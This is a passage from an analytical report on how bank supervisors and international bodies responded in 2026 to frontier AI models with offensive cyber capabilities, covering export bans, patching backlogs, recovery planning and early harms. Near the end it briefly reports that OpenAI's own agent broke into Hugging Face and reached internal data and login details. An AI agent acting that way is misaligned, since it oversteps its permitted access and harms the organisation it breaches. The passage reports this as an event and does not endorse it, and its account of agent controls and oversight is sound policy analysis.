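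Foreign defenders bore much of the burden. On 2 June, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to organisations in several European countries. The European Systemic Risk Board's note *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) described the scheme as "effectively halted" after the order. GLM-5.3's parameters were published 87 days after the extension. An organisation that joined on the first day and lost access for the whole ban would have been without it for more than a fifth of that time.

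On 24 June, while the ban was still in force, APRA said that frontier AI creates "sovereign access" risk, meaning that a foreign government's decision can cut a bank off from a service its critical work depends on. Banks normally plan for a supplier going bankrupt or being attacked. In this case, the supplier was operating normally and willing to provide the service, but its government had forbidden it. A bank that uses an American model to detect intruders therefore needs another tool it can switch to, preferably from another country. Because most leading developers are in the United States and China, that backup may be less capable.

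The ESRB warned that such controls could become permanent or extend to more models. According to the law firm Linklaters, the European Commission's first response is a blueprint for how AI providers can give European organisations access to advanced models for defence. The Commission planned it for the last quarter of 2026. The blueprint is guidance, so it can make access easier to arrange but cannot override an American export order.

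### Faster execution or new rules?

Crisanto and colleagues conclude from their review that banks need to carry out existing practices much faster, and that frontier AI does not need fundamentally different rules. They make some exceptions for banks that use AI agents themselves. They say those banks should keep an inventory and activity logs, limit what the agents can access, require human approval for high-impact actions, and have a reliable way to stop an agent.

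This view has good support. Weak login checks and unpatched known flaws remain the leading causes of breaches, and existing rules already cover both. Banks had also left older problems unsolved, and new rules would do little for a bank that hasn't followed the existing ones. Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) reported that one weak point in the ECB's first cyber stress test was how banks would keep their business running after a hack. Almost two years later, Buch was still urging banks to deal with open findings from that test.

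The review mainly records what authorities chose to do. They could use existing rules at once, whereas a new law would have taken years, so they would probably have started with existing rules even if those were inadequate. Their agreement on using existing rules is therefore weak evidence that those rules are enough.

The ESRB, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, adopted its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board on systemic cyber risks* (2026) on 25 June and published it with the ECB's letter. The ESRB said that no fully effective framework existed for limiting the danger if attacks hit many institutions at once. In an accompanying note, it explained why speed alone may not be enough.

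Banks usually rank flaws by severity and fix the worst first. This method works while serious flaws are rare, because each one needs its own assessment and each patch needs testing. If a bank can handle 20 critical patches a week and suppliers start sending 30, it will have a backlog of 260 after 26 weeks, and a new patch will wait 13 weeks. If the bank works 25% faster, the backlog still reaches 130 and the wait is about five weeks. The queue disappears only once the bank can handle all 30. Until then, attackers can also combine lesser flaws that the bank has left for later.

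The rules can also slow a bank down. They require it to test and approve changes, because a bad patch can stop payments as effectively as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost the Fortune 500 an estimated $5 billion or more. But attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. The ESRB says that current models can turn a patch into a usable attack in much less than a day. If testing takes three days, a bank that follows its own change rules is exposed for at least two days.

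A bank cannot protect itself from a flaw in a cloud service or open-source library that hundreds of others also use. DORA exempts some firms from keeping its register of suppliers, and the ESRB doubts that the registers cover suppliers further down the chain. It concluded that institutions could not do enough by acting individually, and that AI developers, software companies, open-source maintainers and authorities had to work together.

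The ESRB's argument is limited by its heavy reliance on what developers had reported about their own models. The ESRB also expected defenders to gain the advantage in the longer run, and it did not ask for DORA's repeal. The EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets agreed with its warning but still called DORA and the AI Act a solid foundation. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) describes their joint statement as building on the existing framework.

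The BIS paper's conclusion holds better as advice to a single bank than as advice to authorities. A bank can patch, control access and keep backups without any new theory. But only supervisors can settle the conflict between patching quickly and testing carefully, because they will judge the bank afterwards. The Institute of International Finance, which represents banks, proposes that supervisors accept more planned downtime as evidence of responsible security. Banks have an interest in being forgiven for outages, but the proposal addresses a real gap, because a bank that expects criticism for a two-hour shutdown on a Tuesday will wait until the weekend to install the patch.

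### From August to December

By late summer, supervisors were giving more attention to recovery. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a letter of 28 August to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. Writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international advisory body, Bailey warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms share a few suppliers.

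The FSB wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. This is more demanding than restoring last night's backup, which may bring back the intruder's hidden access along with the bank's data. The FSB can set such a standard but cannot impose it, so the standard's effect depends on national supervisors.

Those supervisors became more insistent in the autumn. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported on 13 October that three leading American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, relied on AI agents for defence, and could control those agents. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.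 One senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months. The sources are unnamed, and the executive's forecast is one person's view, but the British and European pressure matches what both authorities said in public.

No public evidence yet shows whether the plans that euro-area banks submitted are any good. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for finance ministers on 9 November, said only that the ECB was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and share good practice. Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats* reports that the review was still under way in early December.

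The banks' starting point looks poor. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's annual review found deficiencies in cyber security or other technology at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The review did not grade the action plans, and a deficiency can be minor. But DORA had applied for almost two years, so the figures support the BIS paper's view that banks need to carry out existing rules. They also give reason to doubt that another request will be enough. The ECB's *Priorities & risks*, which sets out its work for 2027–29, says it will ask banks with unresolved material shortcomings to step up their efforts to fix them.

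### What was ready and what was improvised

Earlier preparation saved the most time on measurement, since it let AISI publish results on day 6. British supervisors already met the industry regularly through the resilience group, which held a webinar on frontier AI the day before the joint statement and published its guidance within weeks. In February, two months before the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had started a scheme to verify security professionals. By 7 May it had extended the scheme to GPT-5.5 and begun offering a version of the model for defenders.

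Having legal powers ready did less to speed up the response. DORA let the ECB demand plans without new legislation, but the ECB's letter took 91 days, more than twice as long as the British statement. The ESRB's warning, adopted on 25 June, already included the October deadline, so the ECB had apparently decided on the request at least 12 days before it wrote to the banks. The ECB could have sent the letter in April if it had drafted it in advance, leaving only the model's name and the dates blank. If banks had received it on 15 April and had the same 116 days to respond, their plans would have been due on 9 August, before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

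Authorities had to improvise most of the arrangements for acting together:

- Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore set up new groups in which officials and companies could share information.
- Germany's supervisor, BaFin, created a division for short, targeted technology inspections, because full ones take too long.
- The United States had to create a clearing house for flaws.
- European authorities had no agreed way to get access to the models, and started planning one only after the first wave of access had gone mainly to American institutions.

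The export ban was also improvised, using a power designed to control trade, and it left no standing procedure that a bank or developer could plan around. The BaFin division and the new task forces could respond to an attack by any model, so they will be ready for the next jump in capability if governments keep funding them.

### The harm so far

By early December, no publicly known AI attack had stopped a major payment, clearing or settlement system, though some financial firms had suffered attacks that involved AI. Anand and colleagues report CrowdStrike's finding that a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Attackers were already using Claude Code before Mythos Preview, so the case is not clear evidence of harm from the new capability. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agent is better evidence of what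 the newest models can do. The agent reached some internal data and login details but did not alter anything the public uses.

The defensive measures also did some damage. Customers lost access to two products for 19 days, and defenders lost time. Rushed patching can cause outages, though no large outage from it is publicly known.

The lack of a disaster is only weak evidence about whether the banks' preparations worked. By early December, criminals had been able to run GLM-5.3 without restrictions for only about 14 weeks, and many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were still unpatched. Some harm may also be hidden. The ESRB warned that attackers could use unknown flaws to enter critical systems and stay there, stealing data over a long period or preparing to disrupt many firms at once. A bank with poor monitoring might have such an intruder and still report no incidents that autumn.
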